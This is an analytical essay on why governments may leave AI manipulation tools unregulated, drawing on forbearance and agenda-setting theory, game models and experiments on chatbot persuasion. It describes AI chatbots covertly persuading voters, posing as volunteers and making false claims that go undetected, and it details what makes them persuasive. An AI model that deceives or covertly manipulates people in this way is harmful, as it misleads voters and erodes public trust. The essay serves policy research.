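# Why governments sometimes prefer to leave AI manipulation tools unregulated

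## What AI manipulation tools are and how governments leave them unregulated

AI manipulation tools are AI systems that people use to influence others covertly or deceptively, together with the surveillance systems that supply the data. Political campaigns, intelligence services, advertisers and fraudsters all have uses for them. Governments can regulate these tools, but they can also benefit from them. Some have written rules, while others have left the tools alone, exempted their own police and security services, or let a law go unused. Strategic non-regulation means leaving an activity without effective rules because the lack of rules benefits those who could make them. It is usually easy to find where effective rules are missing, but much harder to establish that they are missing for this reason.

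The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion gives them honest arguments so that they come to hold the new belief as their own. Researchers disagree about where the line runs, which makes it harder for legislatures to forbid one and permit the other. Much depends on how someone uses a tool. A chatbot that argues for a tax cut is persuading if it introduces itself as a campaign's software, but it comes closer to manipulation if it uses a volunteer's name, even if every argument it sends is sound.

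### Four kinds of tool

A deepfake is AI-made audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The software learns a person's face, voice or way of moving from existing recordings and uses it to generate new footage or speech. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes four common varieties: swapping one face for another, altering the mouth to match new audio, cloning a voice, and generating a whole scene from a written description. Its test is whether the result creates a credible false impression of who did what, when or where, so cropping a photograph or correcting its colour does not count. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can also claim that it is AI-made, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend.

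Persuasive chatbots run on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. An operator gives the model approved material and instructs it to persuade people. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that such a system can hold thousands of conversations in a day. In American campaigns, a human usually writes the first text message and the AI takes over when the voter replies. The chatbots' strength seems to lie in supplying a lot of information very quickly, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper also says that covert influence operations (organised efforts to shape opinion, usually with the sponsor hidden) reportedly use them.

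Other systems use personal data to predict who will respond to which message, then choose what each person sees. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), a law on political advertising, distinguishes targeting techniques from ad-delivery techniques. Targeting directs an advertisement to a particular person or group, or excludes them, usually with tailored content. Ad delivery uses automated optimisation to increase an advertisement's circulation, reach or visibility, and can have effects the sponsor did not intend.

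The remaining kind is surveillance systems. Facial recognition software measures a face in an image and compares it with stored faces, either to confirm a claimed identity or to find out who somebody is. Other systems analyse records in bulk. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) described how AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data about a person's movements, web browsing and associations into a picture of that person's life. Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes Claude, and was explaining why it would not let the US defence department use its models for mass domestic surveillance.

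### Why persuasion and surveillance belong together

Camera networks and persuasive chatbots are linked by data on people, though they seem to be matters for different laws. Tailoring a message to a person requires knowing something about them. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) breaks political micro-targeting into three steps: collecting personal data, using it to find groups likely to be susceptible to a certain message, and sending them tailored messages. The first two steps are surveillance.

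Dobber and colleagues illustrate the difference between ordinary targeting and micro-targeting with a Green Party campaign in Amsterdam. If the party picks a neighbourhood where turnout was low and its own vote high, and sends everyone there the same message, that is ordinary targeting. It becomes micro-targeting when the party skips people who will never vote Green and sends separate messages to those who want cheap solar panels, fewer cars or a softer line on immigration. This can be done with simple data. DENK, a Dutch pro-immigrant party, reached its likely voters by advertising to people who used a SIM card for cheap calls outside the EU, most of them immigrants. DENK also experimented with a false advertisement in the style of its rival Geert Wilders's party, promising to "cleanse" the Netherlands after the election, to scare its own supporters into voting. Dobber and colleagues point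 out that such an appeal could easily be sent to the owners of those SIM cards.

Language models have made the middle step, working out who is susceptible, much cheaper. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats by their Reddit comments. The models made a separate guess from each user's comments in each forum and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each user's final label was the majority among the most confident guesses. Working only from non-political topics, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.80 on a measure of accuracy where random guessing yields 0.5. On a debating site it scored 0.69. The model needed only a prompt, with no special training. The Reddit result probably overstates the method's accuracy, since the study chose users who had been warmly received in one of two partisan forums,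 and their politics are likely easier to infer than the average citizen's. Even so, a campaign only needs its targeting to work better than a blanket mailing, though how much tailoring adds to a message's effect is disputed.

Campaign chatbots collect information about voters and try to persuade them in the same conversation. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reported that the bots record what each voter wants and that campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. If a voter mentions a burglary and asks about police numbers, for example, the bot replies with an argument and records the voter's concern about crime.

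Rules on personal data also regulate persuasion in practice. The EU's general data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive information and restricts their use. Dobber and colleagues judge that European privacy law makes micro-targeting harder than it is in the United States, though it has no rules specific to the practice. A government that keeps the trade in personal data open so that its own agencies can buy from it also lets campaigns buy from it.

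### Five ways to leave a tool unregulated

There are five ways a country with a parliament, an election commission and a police force might end up without effective rules on any of these tools.

1. No one proposes a rule. Campaigns clone their opponents' voices in two elections running, and no minister or member of parliament drafts a bill.
2. Someone proposes a rule and someone else blocks it. A bill to label deepfakes has the votes to pass, but the committee's chair never schedules one.
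3. A rule exempts the state. Parliament bans live facial recognition in public places "except for purposes of national security", and the police decide what those are.
4. A rule exists, but its enforcer does not act or cannot. The election commission may fine campaigns that pass off chatbots as volunteers, and in four years it opens no case.
5. The authorities apply a rule only to some. Police arrest an opposition blogger over a doctored video of the president, while the governing party's doctored videos stay online.

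The idle election commission is the hardest of these to interpret. Political scientists have terms for it that come from research on squatters, street vendors and unlicensed taxi drivers in Latin America. In *Voting for Forbearance*, Alisha Holland (2015) asked why politicians there so often let such people break the law, and used three tests to separate the possible answers. The first is whether the state has the capacity to enforce the law. If it lacks the staff or money, the result is weak enforcement, which no one has chosen. The second is whether officials who have the capacity choose to hold back. If they don't, the law is enforced. The third is whether officials who hold back can change their minds. A state that formally gives up its right to punish has legalised the conduct. The remaining case is forbearance, the deliberate, revocable non-enforcement of a law by officials who could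 enforce it. Holland's example is President Obama's decision in 2012 to suspend the deportation of young undocumented immigrants. The immigration authorities had the agents and the budget and were legally directed to act, and a later president could reverse the order.

Under this scheme, an election commission shows weak enforcement if nobody on its staff can recognise a chatbot, and forbearance if it has received many complaints but a minister has privately asked it not to act on them. The two look the same from outside. Forbearance is also politically useful because officials can revoke it at any time, which gives them leverage over everyone who is breaking the law.

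Forbearance towards AI manipulation tools will probably leave less of a public record than the forbearance in Holland's cases. A mayor who spares street vendors often says so because the leniency wins poor voters, but a minister is unlikely to campaign on tolerating fake volunteers.

Selective enforcement means applying a rule to opponents or the public while sparing the government and its allies. Holland quotes a line ascribed to the Brazilian president Getúlio Vargas: "For my friends, everything; for my enemies, the law." This combination of forbearance for one group and ordinary enforcement for the rest is somewhat easier to diagnose, because a police force that can trace and arrest an opposition blogger can hardly claim that it lacks the means to trace a governing party's video team.

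When a government doesn't enforce a law, the effect depends on who else can sue. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), compares American state laws on deepfakes in political advertising. In most states with such laws, a candidate depicted in a deepfake can sue the ad's sponsor. California lets anyone sue. In a few states, including Maryland, only the state can enforce the law, so it goes unenforced if a single office does not act.

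### State, governing party, politician

In ordinary speech "the government" covers three actors, and a gap that suits one of them may hurt another.

The state consists of the civil service, the armed forces, the police and the intelligence agencies, which stay when ministers leave. Its interest in these tools is therefore fairly steady. An agency that buys location data, for example, will want to keep buying it whoever wins the next election. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Müller (2020) names secret services and other state agencies that depend on surveillance, along with business lobbies, as sources of pressure on civil liberties.

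The governing party is the party or group that controls the body able to make or block the rule in question. It wants to win, so it cares about its advantage over its rivals. NPR's experts thought Republican campaigns were adopting AI faster than Democratic ones. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, suggested this was because arguments over AI's environmental footprint and its effect on jobs and unions matter more on the left. If the experts are right, a ban on campaign chatbots would currently hurt Republicans more than Democrats, but that would change once Democrats caught up.

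Individual politicians have a personal stake in regulation because it can affect their careers and reputations, and because their faces can be faked. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lacked local consent. His campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters, which he called probably its most complicated decision. A candidate in that position could sincerely support a rule that bound all candidates but refuse to give up the tools while others kept using them. Similarly, a member of parliament may fear becoming the victim of a deepfake and still value the freedom to dismiss an embarrassing recording as fake.

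These interests can conflict within a single administration. An intelligence service worried about foreign interference might want a strict deepfake law while the governing party's campaign staff do not. Holland notes more generally that those who design a rule and those who implement it can want different things. Anyone alleging self-interest therefore has to name the actor who gained from the gap and show that the same actor had the power to close it.

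### Gaps without a motive

The lack of a rule does not by itself show that anyone wanted to avoid one. Amodei says some AI-driven domestic surveillance is legal in the United States because the law has not yet caught up with the technology. That is plausible as a partial explanation, since nobody wrote the older privacy statutes with such systems in mind. But he also notes that members of both parties in Congress have opposed the government's purchase of Americans' data, and the longer a gap stays open after legislators learn of it, the less slowness explains it.

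Governments also have good reasons to hesitate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that manipulative output is difficult to identify and that measures against it will probably curtail useful educational and commercial products. Müller notes that to enforce a right in the digital world, a wronged person has to find the responsible company, prove what it did, perhaps prove intent, and find a court that accepts the case and can enforce its decision. He also expects those with power to resist restrictions, but these practical obstacles would exist without their resistance. Still, the obstacles only partly excuse inaction. The EU has written a law on political targeting that requires labels and disclosure of who paid, and according to the European Commission, the EU's executive, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

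Holland observes that governments sometimes avoid enforcing a law by withdrawing resources, so a regulator may be understaffed by choice. Her later article, *Forbearance* (2016), offers methods for telling politicians who are unable to enforce a law from those who are unwilling. According to her earlier paper, non-enforcement is uniform where a state simply lacks staff or money. An election commission that overlooks every party's chatbots may well be short of people, but a shortage is a poor explanation if it overlooks only the governing party's. This comparison works only where a rule exists. Without a rule, the evidence has to come from abandoned drafts, votes, lobbying records, and what the government was doing with the tool in the meantime.

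## How an absence of rules can benefit a governing party

Models of regulation often leave out what a government might gain from having no rules. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, model a game among a government, AI companies and users. The companies produce true or false information, the users adopt it or ignore it, and the government decides whether to regulate. Regulating costs the government C in administration and brings it a benefit B, plus a return R when users adopt true information. If it doesn't regulate, it suffers a loss D from the spread of misinformation and the decline of public trust, whatever the others do. Regulation gains ground whenever

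xyR + B + D > C

where x is the share of companies producing true information and y the share of users adopting what companies produce. In this model a government has only one reason to leave misinformation alone, which is that regulating costs too much.

Suppose we add a term G for what the people in office gain from false information. Regulation then becomes more common only if xyR + B + D exceeds C + G, and a large enough G will prevent regulation from spreading even if administration is free. The gain and the loss also tend to fall on different people, since a governing party wins votes with its doctored videos while the state and the public bear most of the loss of trust.

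### What persuasion is worth to those in power

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) gives one account of what G might consist of. In its model, a ruling elite, whose motives may be public-spirited or selfish, chooses between two policies in each period. Chance events determine which policy it prefers, so its preference may change from one period to the next. It can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. It can also pay to shift public opinion, but each additional point costs more than the last.

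Kunievsky uses Δ for the largest shift in public support that is worth its cost to the elite. It is the shift that costs exactly H, the value to the elite of getting its way. For illustration, if H is 1 and the cost is 25 times the square of the shift, Δ is 0.2, or twenty percentage points. An elite with no future to consider will then raise a policy from 35 per cent support to half, but will give up on one with 25 per cent. If AI reduces the multiplier from 25 to 4, Δ becomes 0.5, which is enough to bring any policy to half.

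An elite that does have a future to think about has a reason to avoid consensus, even in favour of its own policy. It may want the opposite policy next year, and a public divided down the middle is cheap to tip either way. Kunievsky proves that a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, which he calls the "polarization pull", and that cheaper persuasion makes each move larger. (Polarization here means only closeness to an even split. It has nothing to do with how much the two sides dislike each other.)

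The result changes in a second version, where two elites with opposite wishes take turns in power and an evenly divided public benefits the successor. The elite in office may therefore push opinion to a point just outside its rival's reach, a "semi-lock". That point is 70 or 30 per cent support with the first set of numbers above, but only unanimity would be safe with the second. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, opinion returned to an even split when costs were low, because neither elite could deter the other.

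The model has no regulator, but a rule against covert AI persuasion would presumably make shifting public opinion more expensive. A single elite would never want such a rule, because it could do everything it does now more cheaply without one. With two elites, it depends on where opinion stands. Suppose 75 per cent of the public already supports what the outgoing elite wants. The incoming rival can reverse that majority if persuasion is cheap, but if it is expensive, the rival can't afford to shift opinion by 25 points, and the outgoing elite may still get its way after it leaves. The outgoing elite would therefore welcome a rule that bound its successor.

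The model's main weakness is its lack of data. Kunievsky assumes that spending reliably shifts opinion, with no backlash when people discover who paid, but experiments are needed to show how far real AI tools shift voters. The assumption that only the party in power can persuade fits state television better than chatbots, which any campaign can rent.

### Keeping a rule from being proposed or used

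A party that benefits from an absence of rules needs a way to preserve it, ideally without having to vote against a popular bill. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) gives the classic account of how a group can do this. In studies of American towns, sociologists kept finding power concentrated in a few hands, while political scientists, who recorded who proposed what and who won, kept finding it widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz objected to the political scientists' approach because a group can also use power by sustaining values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up at all.

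One of Bachrach and Baratz's examples is Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl noticed that a citizens' commission there made no proposals of its own and never vetoed the mayor's, and he concluded that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would oppose.

A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, named the practice "nondecision-making": limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They distinguished it from deciding not to act, which is still a decision. Their example comes from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town where school administrators had real grievances. But rural values prevailed, few professionals held leading posts, and the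 town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote. The administrators expected any complaint to fail, so they never made one, and no one had to rule against them.

Campaign chatbots could stay out of an election bill in the same way. The civil servant drafting it might know that the minister's party relies on them, expect any clause on them to be crossed out, and so leave it out. The theory distinguishes people who benefit from existing arrangements from people with a grievance. It assumes that the aggrieved can foresee defeat, so no proposal, vote or refusal takes place.

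Bachrach and Baratz's theory of how issues are kept off the agenda is hard to test. They concede that the most successful manoeuvre of this kind can't be identified with decisions on any specific issue. To critics who say that nobody can observe a non-event, they answer that an observer can see the grievance and the procedures holding it back, and can study how one affects the other. That seems right as far as it goes. If candidates keep complaining about cloned voices, and a single committee chair controls which bills the committee hears, an observer can see both facts. But one would also expect silence if few voters cared. They also allow that people may dominate without being conscious of it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. Such people benefit from the absence of rules without having chosen it, so it isn't strategic non-regulation.

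Bachrach and Baratz make a firmer prediction about issues that reach the political agenda. They expect those who gain from existing arrangements to use procedures directly and consciously against the people demanding change. Most of the usable evidence should therefore date from after the first scandal or bill.

After a bill has passed, the party can still decline to enforce it. Holland argues that politicians practise this kind of forbearance because it helps them at elections. Poor voters take a mayor's leniency towards squatters or street vendors as a sign of whose side the mayor is on. In her survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 per cent of poor voters thought that a candidate who promised not to enforce such laws served their interests, against 25 per cent for a candidate who planned to enforce them. Leniency can also be worth a lot of money to those who benefit from it. In *Why all the illegal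 street vending*, Holland reports that vendors in Lima told her a place on the central streets was worth about $1,560 a year to them, while the city's largest formal welfare programme paid poor families around $115.

This motive doesn't carry over easily to AI manipulation tools. Holland expects rich and poor alike to reject leniency that mainly benefits the better off, and a tool that helps whoever has a campaign budget does little for the poor. A governing party that spares such tools would gain votes from the tools' effect on voters rather than from their gratitude. Holland's definition still applies, and her abstract for *Forbearance* mentions politicians who withhold sanctions for rents (private gains from office) as well as for votes.

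Holland's methods for telling unwillingness from inability carry over much better. One is to compare enforcement with resources over time. In Bogotá, operations against street vendors plummeted after 2003, when mayors began to draw their strongest support from the poor, even though the police budget rose in later years. One mayor, Luis Garzón, said openly that he was "not going to tell the police to repress". Another method is to compare districts policed by the same force. Santiago has a single well-trained police force for the whole city, but it carried out fewer operations against vendors in poor districts. In the statistical appendix to her article, Holland also checks ordinary crime. Arrests in Santiago followed the number of reported crimes and did not fall with a district's poverty, so the police could evidently do their work in poor districts. Holland advises substantial caution about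 those estimates because there are only 34 districts.

The method best suited to an election commission is to follow cases through each stage of enforcement and see where they stop. To study squatting in Bogotá, Holland estimated the number of land occupations from 23,024 new temporary water connections. She then counted the occupations inspectors detected with the help of satellite images, the cases local officials opened, the demolition orders courts approved, and the orders mayors signed and carried out. In Lima, evictions that needed a local mayor's cooperation almost never went ahead.

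A researcher could also examine how complaints about AI-made campaign material end. If most cases end because nobody can establish who sent the messages, the commission probably lacks technical staff. If its investigators identify the sender and the cases then end at a vote of the commissioners, a lack of skill doesn't explain the outcome.

### Waiting while an industry grows

A government could also end up without effective rules even if its policymakers want only the public good. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes regulation as a race between a policymaker who is still learning about a technology and an industry that is gaining political strength.

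The policymaker in this account is "socially-minded", and the opponent is the AI industry. Callander makes two main assumptions. The first is that people learn what harm a technology does mostly by using it, so the policymaker learns faster as the industry grows. The second is that an industry gains political strength as it grows economically. That strength depends on how many voters work in the industry or its supply chain, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the industry has, and whether its voters live where the electoral system gives them more influence. A policymaker who waits to find out which rule is best may therefore learn the answer only when the industry is strong enough to block that rule. As a warning, Callander cites cryptocurrency, whose companies became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

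Asking the companies for information doesn't solve the problem, because they hope to profit. Callander refers to earlier work with Hongyi Li showing that it is hard to get firms to reveal what they know about harms, and harder the more they compete.

Callander offers no formal proof or test against data, so nobody knows how often policymakers lose this race or how long it lasts. The account is harder to apply to governing parties for a larger reason. Callander grants that not all policymakers are public-minded but builds the account around one who is, so it explains gaps that nobody in government wanted.

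Almost any long delay has more than one possible explanation. A ministry that spends four years on consultations about deepfakes may be protecting its party, or it may be learning slowly while its opponents grow.

A party that runs its own chatbots has seen what they can do, so it has less excuse for not knowing than a party that only reads about them. Callander says interest groups generally obtain representation by delivering votes, whether through donations, a favourable message or organisation. This applies in an unusually literal way to companies that sell campaign tools, because a company whose software persuades voters on a party's behalf delivers votes as its product. In that case, the party may not mind if regulation falls behind the technology.

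### Rulers who expect to lose

A governing party's preference for no rules, or for rules that bind only others, may weaken if it expects to lose an election, because its opponents will inherit whatever it leaves behind. Tom Ginsburg's *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* develops this idea into a theory of constitutional courts. Politicians who write a constitution limit their own power when they create courts that can strike down laws, which is puzzling if they are self-interested. Ginsburg explains judicial review as insurance for politicians who expect to lose power, since a court can restrain their opponents. He therefore expects stronger courts where the political future is less certain when the constitution is written.

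To test this, he compared Eastern European countries, relating the design of their constitutional courts to the strength of the largest party in the legislature. He reasoned that a party with a commanding majority needs less insurance. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), he extended the argument to Taiwan, Korea and Mongolia, where constitutional courts had become a real constraint on government in a region whose authoritarian rulers had used law as a tool.

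The theory is hard to measure because it concerns what politicians expect. Researchers usually infer this from the distribution of seats, but a party can hold most of the seats and still expect to lose them. *Duration of the Constitution-Making Process as an Indicator of Post-Constitutional Political Uncertainty*, a later study of the theory, objects that most work measures uncertainty by the gap in seats between the two largest parties, which is quite problematic while a constitution is being written.

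Rules on AI manipulation tools can serve as the same kind of insurance. A party that expects to be in opposition soon has reason to want a law that stops the next government from flooding voters with covert chatbots or buying data on its opponents. But an ordinary statute is weaker insurance than a constitutional court, because a new majority can repeal it or appoint an enforcer who ignores it. The law protects the party only if it is hard to undo.

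Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency, which supermajority requirements such as the filibuster in the US Senate would help protect from later political interference. He offers this as a remedy for industry pressure, but it fits this problem too. Giving candidates a right to sue would also help, since they could use it without the new government's permission.

### An invented example

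Invented numbers can show how these motives combine. Two parties each care about their lead over the other, measured in percentage points of the vote. The governing party gains 2 points from AI manipulation tools and its rival gains 1.5, perhaps because office brings access to official data. If the rival takes office, the gains swap. The governing party can leave the tools unregulated, pass a neutral rule that removes both gains, or pass a rule and enforce it selectively so that only the party out of office loses its gain. Passing the selective rule loses the governing party 0.6 points, because courts, journalists and uneasy allies object. Let q be the chance that the governing party loses office before the rule takes effect.

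With no rule, the party leads by 0.5 points if it stays in office and trails by 0.5 if it doesn't. If q is the probability that it leaves office, its expected lead is 0.5(1 − q) − 0.5q = 0.5 − q. Under the neutral rule, its lead is 0 in either case. Under the selective rule, it leads by 2 if it stays and trails by 2 if it doesn't. After subtracting the 0.6 that applies in either case, its expected lead is 2(1 − q) − 2q − 0.6 = 1.4 − 4q.

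| Chance of losing office (q) | No rule | Neutral rule | Selective rule | Best for the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | Selective rule |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | No rule |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | −1.0 | Neutral rule |

A governing party does better with a selective rule than with no rule when 1.4 − 4q is greater than 0.5 − q, which is when q, its chance of losing, is below 0.3. It does better with no rule than with a neutral rule when q is below 0.5. So a party that feels safe writes a rule and enforces it against its opponents, a party that expects to win but has real doubts leaves the tools unregulated, and a party that expects to lose supports neutral rules.

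The middle range exists only because the selective rule carries a penalty. Without that penalty, the selective rule would beat no rule all the way up to q = 0.5, and leaving the tools unregulated would never be the best choice. As the penalty grows, the range in which no rule is best widens, and at 1.5 points it covers every value of q below 0.5. This suggests, though invented numbers can't prove it, that governments mainly choose strategic non-regulation in countries where courts and newspapers impose a large penalty on selective enforcement. Elsewhere, one should expect governments to adopt rules and apply them to the opposition.

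The example assumes no penalty for passing the neutral rule, which favors the insurance argument. If there were a penalty, for example because companies lobbied against the rule, the party would want it only if its chance of defeat were correspondingly higher. With a penalty of half a point or more, the party would never do better with the rule than without it, even if it were certain to lose.

The example also assumes that the party in office gains more from the tools. That seems reasonable for tools that use government data, but with campaign chatbots the advantage may belong to whichever party adopted them first. Experts who spoke to NPR thought the Republicans had done so. Such a party keeps its advantage in opposition, so it gains 0.5 points without a rule whether it wins or loses, and never wants a neutral rule.

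The party estimates q itself, and politicians are often wrong about their prospects. A defender of the theory can therefore explain almost any behaviour after the event by choosing a suitable value of q. Watching one party over time is a fairer test. If its members of parliament resist a neutral rule when they are well ahead in the polls but support it a year before a likely defeat, and nothing else has changed, self-interest explains the shift better than principle does.

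### Signs that a gap was chosen

In practice nobody can observe q, and the people involved seldom explain themselves. Outsiders have to rely on circumstantial evidence, and four circumstances suggest that the absence of rules is a choice.

A government that already regulates similar things has trouble claiming that it can't regulate AI manipulation tools. If an election commission checks who paid for television advertisements and fines those who hide it, it already has the lawyers, the powers and the experience to enforce disclosure. Similarly, a government that prosecutes people for insulting the president online can't easily claim that respect for free speech keeps it from labelling deepfakes. But the things compared have to be alike in the ways that matter for enforcement. Disclosure is harder to enforce for a chatbot that talks to voters on their own phones than for a television advertisement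 that anyone can record.

Once there is a bill, an amendment, or a regulator's request for new powers, nobody can say the problem went unnoticed. Opponents' next steps are often more revealing than their opposition. Someone who fears for satire can propose an exemption for it, and someone who thinks a definition is too broad can suggest a narrower one. Such worries are harder to believe when opponents offer no alternative to bill after bill. The absence of a proposal doesn't clear anyone of suspicion, though, since Bachrach and Baratz would expect the most effective control of an agenda to prevent proposals from appearing.

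A gain supplies a motive for leaving AI manipulation tools unregulated if the people who gained also made the decision and could see the gain at the time. Contracts with chatbot vendors, campaign spending reports and police purchases of software can all show this. A gain proves little by itself. Most parties can find some use for these tools, so nearly every government that fails to regulate them will have benefited. Decisions that go against a party's own interest are more informative. If a party blocks a rule even though its rival benefits more from the lack of regulation, its stated reasons deserve to be taken seriously.

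The sign of a deliberate gap that is hardest to obtain is an act or omission traceable to the decision-maker, such as a draft that the minister withdrew, an enforcement budget that fell after the first complaint, or a bill that had the votes but that the chair never scheduled. An omission is evidence only if the person knew of the matter and had the power to act. Bachrach and Baratz sensibly answer the charge of mind-reading by pointing out that courts regularly infer intent from behaviour, and that a researcher who observes a situation in enough detail can do the same. Such evidence also helps to distinguish a deliberate gap from Callander's lost race, in which the records should show that a minister pressed for the rule and was defeated.

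Holland drew part of her evidence from interviews, in which more than two-thirds of the local politicians she asked about street vending said they avoided enforcement because of what they called its social costs. Few politicians would admit to choosing to leave AI manipulation tools unregulated, so the evidence will more often have to come from minutes, budgets, leaked messages and the order of events.

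## How well AI persuasion works and whether voters punish its use

The hypothetical two-party example assumed that AI manipulation tools gave the party in office two extra percentage points. Whether a real party would protect these tools from regulation depends on how much they help and how voters react when they learn the party has used them. Researchers have tested both, mostly through online surveys with paid participants.

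### How far a chatbot moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model for about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side, and 15.2 points if they had initially disagreed. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

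Voters should be harder to persuade about presidential candidates than about policies, because most already have a view of the candidates. A study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, tested whether chatbots could change those views. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot promoting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points toward Trump. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 and 2,118 people. Senior author David Rand said that one participant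 in 10 in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

A campaign could also hire people to do the persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, without telling participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Most of the human persuaders had time to prepare, and the best could win up to £1,000. The table shows the shift in opinion relative to people who chatted about something non-political.

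| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

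These effects fade. In the British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and News Central TV reports that about a third remained in the American experiment. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

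### Why the chatbots persuade

In the British experiments, the most effective instruction to the models was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain prompt. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

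That is a correlation, but the 2026 study included an experiment that comes closer to showing a cause. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. These limits presumably also made the AI less pleasant to talk to, but participants' ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far as their ratings of enjoyment. This fits the explanation that the AI persuades mostly through the information it provides.

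The information doesn't have to be true to persuade people. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 per cent of the time under other prompts but only 62 per cent when told to concentrate on facts. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive. A campaign could probably accept a rule against false claims without losing much persuasive power, provided its chatbot could find enough true ones.

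Tailoring messages to individuals adds surprisingly little. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that messages GPT-4 wrote for a particular person were no more persuasive overall than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, and also saw no clear benefit from interaction. The much larger British study did find a benefit from interaction, but tailoring again added little, 0.43 points on average and never more than one.

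This weakens one reason for a party to protect the trade in personal data. Another reason, that the data helps a party choose whom to message, is unaffected because these experiments tested only what data adds to a message's wording. DENK's advertisements to people with a certain SIM card depended on finding the right audience, and a campaign that can find wavering voters cheaply may gain a lot even if it sends them all the same text.

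### From a paid survey to a campaign

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take a survey and was paid for it. Rand points out that a chatbot can persuade people only if they engage with it, which Waldron calls a high bar. The 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people will give a campaign's text message that long. Some evidence points the other way, since participants in the British study averaged seven exchanges even though they could stop after two and still be paid. But they had sat down to do a survey, while someone who gets a campaign text may be at work or making dinner.

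If a campaign texts a million voters who lean towards its rival, perhaps 2 per cent of them will stay for a conversation like those in the American experiment. That figure is a guess, but it would mean 20,000 conversations. If one person in 25 switches to the campaign's side, it wins over 800 voters. If voting intentions fade as attitudes did, and the conversations took place a month before the election, fewer than 300 will still be on its side on polling day. To increase its lead by two points, a party has to take one voter in every hundred from its rival. At one switch per 25 conversations, a quarter of the electorate would have to talk to the chatbot.

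Covert state campaigns also have to get people's attention without openly paying for it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness.

Rivals can also get the same tools. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies from a small, freely available model at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. A party with a modest budget could therefore catch up. If both sides' chatbots reach the same voters, much of the gain should cancel out.

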